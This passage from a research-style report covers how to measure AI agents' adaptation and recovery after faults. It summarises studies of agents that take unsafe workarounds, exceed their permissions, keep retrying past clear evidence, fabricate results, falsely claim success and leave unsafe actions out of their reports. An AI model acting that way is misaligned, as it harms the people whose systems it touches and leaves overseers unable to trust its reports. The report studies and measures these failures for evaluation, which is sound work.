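Some rankings reversed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change and about 12 points behind both after it. The same thing happened on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped places on Endless Terminals. On TB-Lite, however, the seven models finished in the same order before and after.

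The reversals are somewhat less certain because of how the researchers chose the pairs. To get a mix of easy and hard pairs, they sampled based on how GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller model, Ministral-14B, had done on each. That mix partly determines the average gaps and may also have distorted the gap for GPT-5.4-mini, the model involved in the clearest reversals.

### Recognising a change and finding its cause

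A changed task can be harder for two reasons. The agent has to discover the change, and it may also have more work to do once it knows. To separate these, the researchers made a third version of the Endless Terminals tasks, in which the instructions stated the change but not how to handle it. They then computed

share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) ÷ adaptation gap

Telling the models about the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, with a range from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change, and the rest from difficulties that remained once the models knew about it.

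Discovering a change includes both noticing that something is wrong and working out what. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, labelled each step of the runs on changed tasks. The results for GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 show where a weaker adapter falls behind:

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Identified the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
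| Found a way past the problem | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Repeated a failed approach at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |

Grok detected problems as often as GPT-5.5 but identified their causes much less often. Other weak adapters stopped early. Mistral-Large-3, for example, declared itself finished right after a failed or partly successful step in 31% of its runs, compared with 11% for Kimi.

Every model also did better when it had identified the cause of the problem it got past. GPT-5.5 passed 96% of the runs in which it had first identified the cause and 68% of those in which it had not. For Grok, the figures were 64% and 20%. In SAIL-ON, by contrast, characterising the novelty did not significantly improve adaptation. One possible explanation is that a command-line agent that gets past an obstacle by luck can meet it again a few steps later.

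The labels have two weaknesses. The judge had access to what the change was and whether the run had passed, so it may have credited successful runs with a diagnosis too readily. It also counted a new approach only if that approach had cleared the obstacle, so that row of the table partly measures success.

### Gap, relative loss or success after the change

If B is the success rate before a change and N the rate after it, the adaptation gap is B − N. Testers can also report N alone, or

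relative loss = (B − N) ÷ B

The gap equals B multiplied by the relative loss, so it tends to be larger for a competent agent, which has more to lose.

On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell from solving 21% of the tasks to 7% after the change, losing two-thirds of its successes. GPT-5.4-mini lost 39% of its successes and still solved 47% of the tasks. Mistral looks twice as adaptive when the loss is measured in points (14 against 29), because it had few successes to lose.

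Whether training appears to have helped can also depend on the measure. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways and tested it on Endless Terminals tasks it had not seen. One method, GRPO, reinforces successful runs. Another, ECHO, also teaches the model to predict the terminal's output.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Before | After | Gap | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
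| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, original and changed tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| Same, naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |
| Same, with a reward for trying new fixes | 53.9% | 25.1% | 28.8 | 53% |

With ECHO, the gap between success rates on the original and changed tasks grew from 29.2 to 42.4 points, so by that measure, training made the model less adaptive. But the relative loss fell from 80% to 62%, and the success rate on the changed tasks almost quadrupled. The measures disagree mostly because the untrained model solved only 36.3% of the original tasks, so it could not have lost 42 points even if it had failed every changed task.

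With GRPO on the original tasks, by contrast, the relative loss stayed at 80%, which suggests that the model became better at the tasks but no better at handling changes to them. The gap can also mislead in the other direction. In the bottom row, the gap is smaller than for plain GRPO on the same tasks two rows above, although the model did worse both before and after the change.

Relative loss is usually the better of the two for comparing agents of unequal competence, but it assumes that the change adds a hurdle that an agent clears with some fixed probability, so that N is B times that probability. Someone who cares about failures could reasonably use another scale, and the choice can reverse the comparison. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 lost 23% of its successes and Mistral lost 63%, so Mistral did worse by relative loss. But GPT-5.5's failures rose more than eightfold, from 3% to 25.5%,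 while Mistral's roughly doubled, from 35.5% to 76.4%. The odds of success (successes divided by failures), which treat successes and failures symmetrically, also fell more for GPT-5.5, by a factor of 11 compared with 6 for Mistral.

UndoBench's conditional recovery rate resembles one minus the relative loss, but lucky successes on tasks the agent failed before the change can't offset losses on other tasks. SAIL-ON's reaction scores avoid dividing by the agent's own earlier performance, but they depend on the baseline agent instead.

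A company choosing an agent for a setting that has already changed needs only N. A company planning how many clerks to keep on call needs the gap between B and N, because it gives the number of extra failures. If testers publish both B and N for every agent, readers can calculate the measure they need.

### Ceilings, floors and lucky runs

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to separate the best agents. Four of the seven models solved at least 89% of the original Endless Terminals tasks. The changed tasks are harder and spread these models out, but some of the spread may reflect differences in ordinary competence that the original tasks were too easy to show. A tester could check this by adding unchanged tasks that are as hard as the changed ones. If success on those tasks predicted success after the change equally well, the change would have provided no new information. The AGNI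 study has no such control, although the version that discloses the change is close to one. The reversal on Terminal-Bench 2 is less open to this objection because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 76% of the original tasks there.

Scores can also be near the floor. After GRPO training on the original tasks, Qwen3-8B passed just 2.7% of the changed TB-Lite tasks. That score could hardly have been lower, so the gap mainly reflects how well the model did on the original tasks.

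Selecting tasks that an agent can already do creates a further problem, regression to the mean. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 30% chance on each of another 50. In a single round it passes about 45 of the first group and 15 of the second. If a tester keeps only those 60 tasks and runs them again, the agent will pass about 45. Its success rate will seem to have dropped from 100% to 75%, although neither the agent nor the tasks have changed. A tester can correct for this by rerunning the selected tasks in their original form and using that second result as the baseline for measuring the effect of a change.

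AGNI largely avoids this because it scores each model on five runs of both versions, and most of the models had no part in the selection. But AGNI discards changes that GPT-5.5 never overcomes as well as changes that leave the old solution working, so its average gaps do not estimate how much harm an ordinary software update would do. The averages also probably make GPT-5.5 look better than it should, since the test includes only pairs that it solved at least once in both versions.

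### Losses plotted against general capability

If adaptivity were the same as competence, a general measure of capability should predict it. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentPerturb* with ten models in October. They used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves working across several software applications.

The researchers made 12 altered versions of each task. Each version changed one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools. The change removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. Each model did 300 altered runs per benchmark. When information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking for it. The inputs were faulty from the start, so the test measures how well an agent copes with bad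 information, not how it recovers from a change partway through its work.

The capability scores below come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many other tests. The arrows run from the clean score to the altered one, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Model | Capability | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
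| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0 → 16.4 (31.7%) |
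| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0 → 18.7 (22.1%) |
| Average | | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

Scores fell by a larger proportion on Toolathlon than on APEX-Agents, but the average loss in points was smaller (6.6 versus 15.3). Xu and colleagues divide the loss by the clean score so that models with low clean scores do not look robust just because they have few points to lose.

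More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak. The rank correlations, calculated from the table, are about 0.30 for APEX-Agents and 0.36 for Toolathlon. Neither is statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a test could easily have missed a moderately strong link. The two DeepSeek models differ by one point of capability, yet one lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and the other 46.6%.

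Luck probably accounts for some of this, because each model did each clean task only once. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score and the largest loss, while Kimi-K3 had the lowest clean score and the smallest loss. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern, but probably not a drop as large as 41 points. On Toolathlon, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max have the same altered score of 7.1. GLM's relative loss is 15 points larger only because it solved four of the 25 clean tasks and Qwen solved three.

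The test also shows that agents do not always notice trouble as readily as they did in the AGNI tasks. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the clean one. In 27, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that its input had been altered. Agents often missed the silent faults in ToolMaze too.

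### People after an unforeseen change

Psychologists have asked the same question about people, with general mental ability in the place of a capability index. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change*, studied people doing a complex decision-making task that changed without warning. Their statistical method, a discontinuous growth model, splits each person's performance into four parts. In its simplest form,

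performance = starting level + learning rate × time + jump at the change + change in learning rate × time since the change

The first two parts, basal task performance and skill acquisition, describe competence. Lang and Bliese call the third part, the immediate loss, transition adaptation, and the fourth, the relearning that follows, reacquisition adaptation. The fast-learning railway agent would have a starting level of 90, a learning rate of zero, a drop of 50 points and then a gain of 0.8 points per task until it levels off.

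Lang and Bliese found that performance fell more for people with higher mental ability when the task changed, and found no evidence that these people relearned it faster or slower. If that is right, general ability predicts how well someone does a familiar task, but not a smaller drop or a quicker recovery when the task changes. More able people may have learned the old task more thoroughly and relied more on what they had learned. Or their performance may have dropped more because it started at a higher level, which also inflates the gaps of competent agents.

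An earlier experiment, *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, suggests the opposite. In a three-hour simulation, 73 students made decisions on 75 problems, and the rules for a correct decision changed after the 25th and the 50th without their knowledge. Ability made more difference to performance after the changes than before. *Adaptation of teams in response to unforeseen change* reports a similar result for teams. A communications channel began to fail halfway through the experiment, and among 64 three-person teams, those with more able members adapted better.

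The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. An average over the problems after a change combines the drop, the relearning and the person's general skill, while the growth model separates them. For example, a person who falls from 90 to 60 still scores higher than one who falls from 60 to 50, despite having lost more.

Later research has continued to examine this question. In *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance*, Howe (2019) starts from the finding that the usual benefit of ability may not hold when tasks change. He suggests that able people may "choke", performing worse than expected, and that this depends partly on their goals. The *stasielowicz2020 dataset* (2022) collects 133 results on cognitive ability and adaptation. It records whether each study measured adaptation through ratings or objective scores,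 so researchers can check whether the link with ability depends on the measure.

AGNI has no equivalent of reacquisition, because an agent starts every changed task afresh and never faces the same change with earlier experience of it. Fitting the growth model to agents would require a series of tasks before and after a change, as in the simulated workplaces of Huang and colleagues.

### How separate adaptivity is from competence

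Competence explains most of the differences in the AGNI results. Across the seven models, success before the change correlates with success after it at 0.92 on Endless Terminals, 0.98 on TB-Lite and 0.97 on Terminal-Bench 2. These correlations are high partly because the models range from weak to strong, but a tester could still have predicted the later ranking fairly well from the original scores alone.

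When two scores are so closely related, the difference between them is hard to measure. If both have the same spread and the same reliability r (the correlation between two repeats of the test), and they correlate with each other at c, then

reliability of the gap = (r − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.95 and their correlation is 0.90, the gap between them has a reliability of only 0.50, so half of the variation in that gap across models would be noise. An adaptivity score therefore needs many more runs than a competence score to be equally reliable.

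More reasoning also raised both scores. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 85.4% at low effort to 94.5% at high effort on the original Endless Terminals tasks, and from 41.5% to 61.9% on the changed ones. Kimi-2.6 did best on both at medium effort. This makes the models harder to compare, because the main results for the two GPT-5 models used high effort while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning.

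The best evidence that adaptivity is separate from competence comes from the training experiment, in which the researchers raised one score while the other barely changed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 8,000 original tasks, and another on 4,000 of those plus changed versions of the other 4,000. The two copies did about equally well on original test tasks, passing 56.9% and 56.2%. On changed ones, the first passed 11.1% and the second 27.6%.

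The second copy may have learned the kinds of change that AGNI tends to make rather than a general ability to adapt. On TB-Lite, a different source of tasks, its success rate after a change was 4.1%, compared with 2.7% for the first copy, but AGNI had made those changes too.

If the score measures a quality separate from competence, models should also rank similarly on it from one test to the next. They do in AGNI, where GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the three smallest relative losses on all three task sets, and GPT-5.4-mini always came fourth, even where it had ranked second before the change. In AgentPerturb, however, the models' relative losses on APEX-Agents and Toolathlon have a rank correlation of only about 0.05. Noise in single runs could be hiding a real link, but the two benchmarks also involve different kinds of work, and the most damaging alterations were to the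 written procedures on APEX-Agents and to the user's request on Toolathlon.

Adaptivity is therefore partly separate from competence, at least for command-line work, but nobody has shown that it is one general trait. An agent that copes well with a changed file system may not cope equally well with an outdated refund policy. To test for a general trait, researchers could use several competence tests, including hard ones, to predict how well each model will do after a change, then compare its actual success with the prediction. If the same models beat their predictions when both the kind of work and the kind of change are new, competence alone would not explain their success.

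## Counting unsafe recoveries and correct stops

A recovery rate measures how often an agent finishes its task after a fault, but not how. A railway agent raises its rate if it books through a manager's account without permission, and lowers it if it stops and calls a clerk because the operator has suspended its account. Developers who train or choose agents for a high recovery rate may therefore end up with more dangerous ones. Checking the operator's records reveals some of the harm, such as the duplicate payments in UndoBench, but a ticket bought through the wrong account can look normal there.

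In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked successful runs on τ-bench for violations that a plain success rate doesn't count. τ-bench tests agents serving simulated airline and retail customers under written company policies. The researchers used GPT-5 to check each run for six kinds of violation, such as breaking a policy, misstating it or ignoring the customer's wishes. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the domain. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% to 61%), but Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only successes without violations were counted.

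Not all of these violations were dangerous, since leaving a customer's question unanswered disqualified a success just as a forbidden refund did. But the reversal shows that an agent with a higher success rate can be worse at following the rules.

### Six ways a faulted run can end

| Outcome | Railway example | How a recovery rate counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe recovery | The agent books through another tool it is allowed to use | Success |
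| Justified stop with an accurate report | The operator has suspended the account, and the agent tells a clerk which bookings are outstanding | Failure |
| Premature stop | The agent gives up after a timeout that a retry would have cleared | Failure |
| Over-persistence | The agent keeps trying the suspended account until its budget of steps runs out | Failure |
| False claim of success | The agent reports a booking that does not exist | Failure, or success if the tester believes the agent |
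| Unsafe action | The agent books through an account it has no permission to use | Success if the ticket is valid |

An agent can fail in several of these ways in one run. It might keep trying for too long, then overstep its permissions, then claim a success it did not achieve. A tester who needs one label per run can use the most serious failure, as long as they also keep a record of each one.

Suppose two agents, one careful and one forceful, each complete the same 100 fault-free tasks. The tester then adds a fault to every task. In 60 of them, the agent can still succeed by a permitted route, and in the other 40 only a person can restore access.

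| Outcome | Careful agent | Forceful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe recovery | 50 | 30 |
| Justified stop with an accurate report | 38 | 0 |
| Premature stop | 10 | 0 |
| Over-persistence | 2 | 15 |
| False claim of success | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe action, task finished | 0 | 20 |
| Unsafe action, task unfinished | 0 | 5 |
| Recovery rate | 50% | 50% |

Removing the unsafe successes lowers the forceful agent's score to 30% but still gives the careful agent no credit for its 38 justified stops. Counting both safe recoveries and justified stops gives the careful agent 88% and the forceful agent 30%. This sum also has a weakness, because an agent that diagnosed every fault and then always stopped would score 40%, more than the forceful agent, without recovering from anything.

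Reporting safe recoveries and correct stops as separate rates avoids this. The careful agent recovers safely in 83% of the 60 recoverable tasks and stops correctly in 95% of the 40 blocked tasks. The forceful agent's rates are 50% and 0%, and the rates for the agent that always stops are 0% and 100%. An agent can do well on both only if it can tell the two kinds of task apart.

### When an agent has enough evidence to stop

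To score stopping, a tester has to decide when an agent should have known that it was stuck. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a test around this decision, ImpasseBench, which appeared in October 2026. They took 102 software-repair tasks that agents could solve and added twelve kinds of blocker:

| Group | Blockers | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code the agent may not edit; missing software package; working environment lost early | Check the permitted options, then ask for outside help |
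| Limits on verification | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; working environment lost after an edit | Save the useful work and state what remains unchecked |
| Temporary faults | A version-control command that fails once; a working environment that fails twice | Retry |
| Mismatched task | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report the mismatch |

The researchers tested eight model configurations in 19,371 runs, with a budget of 80 steps. They ran almost every combination of model, task and blocker twice. In the basic version, the agent could already end honestly by marking its work as unverified. The second version added a tool for asking a human and instructions on when to use it.

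For every blocker except the temporary faults, a hidden card lists the evidence the agent must have observed. For a read-only file system, one error message that names the restriction is enough. For source code the agent may not edit, it needs a refused edit and a sign of the cause, such as the files' ownership. A missing package also requires a failed attempt to install it. If the working environment disappears, the agent needs three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of that fault produces the same error twice before it clears.

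Software applies these rules to the log of each run and marks the first step at which they are all met, called t*. Stopping earlier at a persistent barrier is premature, and continuing to try afterwards is over-persistence. The researchers also calculate

share of remaining budget used = tool calls after t* ÷ (80 − t*)

The rules do not prove that a repair is impossible, and researchers choose how many failures the rules require. A few calls after t* may therefore be sensible double-checking, but dozens are hard to justify. An agent that has enough evidence to stop at step 8 but makes 36 more calls has used half of its remaining budget.

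### What the agents did with the evidence

In the basic version, agents facing persistent barriers gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs but exhausted the budget in 33.5% of runs. The next table covers the 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent had sufficient evidence both with and without the tool for asking a human.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which the evidence sufficed | 7.5 | 7.5 |
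| Average tool calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs the agent ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that step | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after t*. This fits their explanation that agents turn to unsafe workarounds after ordinary fixes fail. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, since about 90% of the steps in a run that uses its whole budget come after t*.

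The fall in unsafe requests also has two possible explanations. The tool may have led agents to make better choices, or it may have ended their runs before they made an unsafe request. Budget exhaustion and unsafe requests both fell by roughly 80%, so shorter runs could account for much of the improvement. Either way, a company would have fewer unsafe requests to deal with.

The averages hide large differences between models. Arrows in the next table run from the basic version to the one with the tool, and the last column gives the share of runs in which the agent used the tool.

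| Model | Solved without a blocker | Budget exhausted | Any unsafe request | Asked a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% → 12.2% | 18.0% → 4.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 0.9% | 68.9% |
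| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 19.7% |

Over-persistence and unsafe requests do not always go together. Haiku exhausted its budget far more often than any Gemini model but seldom made an unsafe request. Sol never exhausted its budget but made unsafe requests in 4.1% of runs. A tester who judged safety by wasted steps alone would wrongly rank Sol as safer than Haiku.

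Competence on ordinary tasks did not predict safe behavior either. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest ordinary tasks but made no detected unsafe requests and almost never ran out of steps. It usually ended by submitting its work as unverified, which the basic version accepts as a correct ending. But it rarely used the tool for asking a human, so nobody would have known to restore its access.

To help that model, Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a monitor that alerts it when the visible errors suggest a lasting barrier. On 102 different tasks, the model asked for help in 42.5% of runs with the monitor, up from 16.3% without it. A script removed the barrier after each request, and the share of tasks eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without a barrier, the success rate went from 50.3% to 49.0%. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a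 loss of up to 10.7 points.

### The cost of stopping too soon

Making it easier for agents to stop also led to some premature stops. When the working environment failed twice and then recovered, agents with the tool asked for help unnecessarily in 10 of 816 runs, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. In all ten, the agent submitted no repair and failed the task. In 14 similar runs, the same two models kept working and produced a repair every time, and eight of those repairs passed the tests.

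Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% with the tool. Its nine premature requests can explain at most 4.4 points of that fall, and the rest may be chance. Across all eight models, the change in success on these tasks was too small to distinguish from zero. For most companies, the large reduction in over-persistence would outweigh this effect, but a company whose systems often fail briefly should measure the effect on its own tasks.

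A justified stop is also of little use if the agent's request for help is poor. Terra judged the requests without seeing which model had written them, and found that 74.1% gave a person enough information to take over. Almost all the requests identified the barrier, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done and checked. Kimi asked for help in 82.0% of runs, but only 52.7% of its requests gave enough information.

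These ratings measure completeness, not accuracy. The researchers tried to check the requests against the logs but left out the results because the checks were unreliable. Terra also rated its own requests highest, at 92.1%, so an independent judge would have been better.

### Ordinary errors and unsafe responses

In *Agent Meltdowns* (May 2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues found unsafe behaviour far more often. They define a "meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to an ordinary error, with no attacker involved, whereas Khanal and colleagues had used the word for erratic tool use. The researchers gave agents everyday jobs, such as summarising a file or analysing data from a website, and made something go wrong. They tested nine models and five harnesses, though not in every combination.

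Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents' final reports omitted about half of these behaviours. Some were only plans or failed attempts, but the reports also omitted 41% of the behaviours that agents carried out.

In one run, a website temporarily refused requests for a data file. While searching widely for another copy, the agent found the site owner's contact details and used a simulated email tool to send an unsolicited request for the data. In a trial before the main study, an agent searching for a missing file read test material about biological weapons. The model's provider blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

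The rate depended heavily on the error:

| Error | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
| Website limits the number of requests | 91.7% |
| Protected file | 89.4% |
| Missing file | 80.6% |
| Permission denied | 80.0% |
| Web page not found | 69.5% |
| Web page only partly retrieved | 14.4% |
| Missing software package | 10.6% |

A test with only the last two errors would have produced a rate of about 12%. The overall 64.9% therefore depends on the researchers' mix of errors and doesn't measure how often agents behave unsafely in general use.

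Errors made runs two to three times as long as error-free runs of the same task, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than other runs with errors. The researchers link this to exploration, the agent's search for other ways to finish. Part of the correlation between run length and unsafe behaviour follows from their definitions, because they count broad searching as an unsafe behaviour. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to do something unsafe.

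A small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 gives more direct evidence that persistence matters. It ran the same tasks 40 times normally and 40 times in a mode that makes the agent continue until it reaches its goal. Medium- and high-severity behaviours rose from 39 in the normal mode to 52 in the other.

Limiting the number of steps works badly. A limit of three steps would have prevented 69.8% of the meltdowns but cut short 49.8% of error-free successful runs. A limit of ten would have prevented only 20.0% of the meltdowns and still cut short 10.6% of those successful runs. Marking the evidence point, as ImpasseBench does, avoids penalising a run just because its task is long.

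### Why one study found 65% and the other 4%

In ImpasseBench, 3.8% of the basic runs with a persistent barrier contained an unsafe request. Much of the difference from the other study's 64.9% arises because the two studies count different things.

| | ImpasseBench | *Agent Meltdowns* |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | Five kinds: two involve seeking credentials and three involve tampering with existing tests | Thirteen kinds, including broad searching, contacting strangers, unsupported claims and risky advice to the user |
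| What qualifies | A request for the action, even if the system refuses it | A plan, an attempt or a completed action of medium or high severity |
| Who decides | Fixed rules applied by software | A language model following a written guide |
| Tasks | Repairing code | Reading local files and retrieving web data, with access to the internet |

The number of behaviours counted as unsafe depends heavily on the definition. In the *Agent Meltdowns* counts for GPT-5, attempts to gain higher privileges or open protected files make up about 10% of the recorded behaviours. These are the kinds closest to ImpasseBench's credential categories. Web searching, contacting third parties and unsupported claims make up 43%, and ImpasseBench would not count any of them as unsafe.

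Some of the broader categories are debatable. Jha and colleagues count it as unsafe when an agent asked to summarise a file uses administrator rights that the computer already grants it. Some users will object to this, and others will be pleased. ImpasseBench, by contrast, would miss an agent that emailed a stranger or deleted unrelated files, so its low rate does not prove safe behaviour, as its researchers acknowledge.

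An overcautious judge does not fully explain the high rate. When Jha and colleagues applied the same method to 406 successful runs without errors, it flagged only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. Human experts agreed with the judge on 96.5% of behaviour labels. In 82% of a sample of runs, a second language model agreed with the judge on whether a meltdown had occurred, so the exact rate is less certain than the general finding.

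Instructions can also change how often agents overstep their authority. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions beyond what the user had authorised. When the prompt spelled out the limits, Claude Code never exceeded them. When the researchers deleted only that passage, it exceeded them in 17.1% of runs. Deleting the passage changes what is tested, because the agent then has to infer the limits rather than obey stated ones.

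The rate of out-of-scope actions also varied widely by harness, from 1.1% to 27.7% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harness that prompts the user before continuing had lower rates than those that let the agent proceed. Evaluations should therefore report an unsafe-action rate with the same details as a recovery rate, plus the exact permissions the agent received.

### False results after a tool fails

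Neither study measures well how often agents falsely claim success. ImpasseBench contains 5,674 claims that a repair had passed its checks, but the researchers could confirm only 37 and refute 17. The share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 99%.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and injected nine types of fault. Because they knew the right answers, they could sort 2,100 faulted runs into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications. Giving no answer counted as an honest failure.

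| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

DeepSeek and Haiku are a real pair like the invented one. Their recovery rates differ by less than 5 points, but Haiku fabricated an answer more than three times as often as DeepSeek.

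"Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that an agent presents as fact, even if the agent didn't invent it. In one case, a fault returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up correctly and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. It may not have known that rows were missing, but the report would still mislead its reader.

Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when a faulty tool returned partial data. When a tool denied permission, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. To test whether the tool's reply caused this difference, the researchers varied only what the faulty tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

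Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fabricate because they accept bad data on first contact, not because repeated failures wear down their judgment. When a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. This is a failure of detection, like the silent faults in ToolMaze, and the remedies bear that out:

| Change | Fabrication overall | Fabrication with partial data |
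|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| No written reasoning before acting | 25.6% | 52% |
| Instruction never to invent values | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor that checks answers against tool outputs | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Telling an agent to be honest did not help when it had not noticed the problem. The monitor also helped less in those cases, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the data the agent received.

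False claims are also common in customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the company's database. Agents wrongly claimed to have completed the task in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. They did so in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The domains differ in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not be the only cause of the lower rate.

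Language models used as judges were poor at spotting these false claims from the conversation. They tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with a full description of the task.

### What to record beside the recovery rate

Before the trial, the tester has to write down what the agent may do. In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues lifted their usual restriction on agents restoring their own access to a locked file, and DeepSeek's correct recoveries on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Whether the extra recoveries are safe depends on whether the file's owner would have allowed them. The tester should also mark which faulted tasks have a permitted solution.

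For each run, the tester should then record:

1. The final state of the outside systems, and which of the six outcomes occurred.
2. The step at which the evidence sufficed, and the number of calls the agent made afterwards.
3. Every action beyond the agent's permissions, including refused attempts, and whether the agent disclosed it.
4. What the agent claimed to have done, and whether the claim was true.
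5. For a stop, whether the report correctly describes the barrier, the work already done and the help needed.

Unsafe actions need more than a yes-or-no label. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses separate scores for how far an action exceeds the user's authorisation and how serious its consequences are. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only backup, both without permission, might get the same authorisation score but different consequence scores.

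*Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that make computer-aided designs, proposes two measures. The claim rate is the share of runs in which the agent says it has finished, and claim precision is the share of those claims that are true. Suppose the invented agents claim success whenever they finish a task, and otherwise only in the runs labelled as false claims. The careful agent makes 50 claims, all true. The forceful agent makes 80, of which 50 are true, so its precision is 62.5%. Its 20 unsafe successes count as true claims because it finished those tasks, so precision does not distinguish them from safe ones.

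The number of runs belongs beside every rate, especially a rate of zero. Each Qwen model made no detected unsafe requests in 543 basic runs with persistent barriers. Even if those runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.55%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that met 10,000 such barriers a year would make about 55 unsafe requests on average.

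## What accident records show in driving, aviation and other industries

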